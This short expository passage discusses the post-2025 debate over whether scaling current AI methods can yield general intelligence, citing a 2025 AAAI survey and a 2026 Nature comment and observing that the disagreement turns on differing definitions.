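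Since 2025 the debate has shifted from the Turing test to whether present methods are enough for general intelligence. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. In February 2026 a comment in *Nature* argued that machines already had human-level intelligence. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people can agree about what current models do but set different standards for general intelligence. The survey question has the same weakness as the older predictions about passing the Turing test, because the answer depends on how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach".
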